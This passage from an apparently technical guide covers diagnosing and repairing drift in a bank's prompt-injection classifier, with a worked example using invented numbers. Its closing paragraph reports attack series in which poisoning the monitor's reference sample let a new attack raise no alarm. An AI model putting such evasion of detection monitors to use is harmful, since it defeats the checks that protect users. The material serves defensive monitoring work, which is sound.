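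Sandoval and Topcu ran the fine-tuning step for one episode. It raised the classifier's own recall by 6.3 points, but the classifier then blocked too many safe items in four of five runs. Refitting the probe corrected this.

### From alarm to repair

After an alarm, the owner can narrow down the cause by re-scoring the anchors with the evaluator, having people relabel some of the anchors under the current rules, and having people label a sample of fresh traffic.

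| Anchor scores | Human labels on anchors | Fresh traffic | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Not yet informative | Evaluator change | Restore the old version, or test the new one fully |
| Same | Changed | Errors under the new rules | Policy shift | Relabel the affected examples, then update the policy text or retrain |
| Same | Same | Recall or false positive rate worse | Input shift | Move the threshold if the ranking holds, otherwise re-tune |
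| Same | Same | Only precision changed | Base-rate shift | Correct the scores and reset the threshold |
| Same | Same | No loss | Harmless change or false alarm | Update the monitor's reference |

Several causes can occur together, so after fixing one the owner should repeat the checks.

This example applies the procedure to one metric, using invented numbers. A bank's prompt-injection head scores 100,000 texts a week, of which 2% are unsafe. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. The bank then starts accepting uploaded documents, which make up 20,000 of the 100,000 texts. An embedding monitor raises an alarm that week, although the flag rate has barely moved, from 6.7% to 6.4%. The head's owner saves the week's texts and scores, and lists what else changed.

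The head gives all 200 anchors exactly their stored scores, so the evaluator hasn't changed. Two people relabel 50 anchors without seeing the old labels and agree with 49 of them, which gives no sign of a policy shift. Recent samples of chat messages show no loss either. The owner therefore samples the uploaded documents by score:

| Old head's score | Documents | Labelled | Unsafe among labelled | Estimated unsafe |
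|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 15,000 | 500 | 5 | 150 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 4,000 | 200 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 150 |

At the threshold of 0.5, the head catches 150 of an estimated 400 unsafe documents, or 38%. Recall could be anywhere from 25% to 48% given the uncertainty about the lowest band alone, but even 48% is far too low. The weekly random sample would probably have taken months to reveal the problem, because recall over all traffic has fallen only to about 80%.

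Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would raise recall on documents to 63% but flag 24% of the safe ones. The head receives the documents in full, so missing text isn't the cause, and the owner decides to re-tune. Meanwhile, the owner tests a prompted judge on the same 900 labelled documents and then uses it to screen the uploads. At the prices Goel and colleagues give for GPT-4.1, the screening costs $40 to $72 a week.

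The 900 documents have now served their purpose as a test, so the owner can train on them. The training set also includes old examples and 60 more unsafe documents that the judge found and people confirmed. The new head scores the following week's uploads without making any decisions, and people label another 900:

| New head's score | Documents | Labelled | Unsafe among labelled | Estimated unsafe |
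|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 17,500 | 600 | 1 | 29 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,300 | 150 | 3 | 26 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1,200 | 150 | 42 | 336 |

Estimated recall is now 86%, with a false positive rate of 4.4%. The lowest band again makes the recall estimate uncertain, with a range from 64% to 92%. The owner can be confident that the new head is much better than the old one, but not that it has reached the original 90%. The two samples took about 120 person-hours to label, with two people spending two minutes on each document.

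The system can switch adapters for each text, so the bank uses the new adapter only for uploads and keeps the old one for chat messages. This avoids any risk of forgetting on chat. The owner stores the new adapter's anchor scores, adds some labelled documents to the anchor set and includes uploads in the embedding monitor's reference sample.

The reference sample shouldn't contain an unusual number of attacks. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of attacks in which each repaired attack became part of the monitor's normal traffic. Two of them ended with a new attack that set off no alarm.
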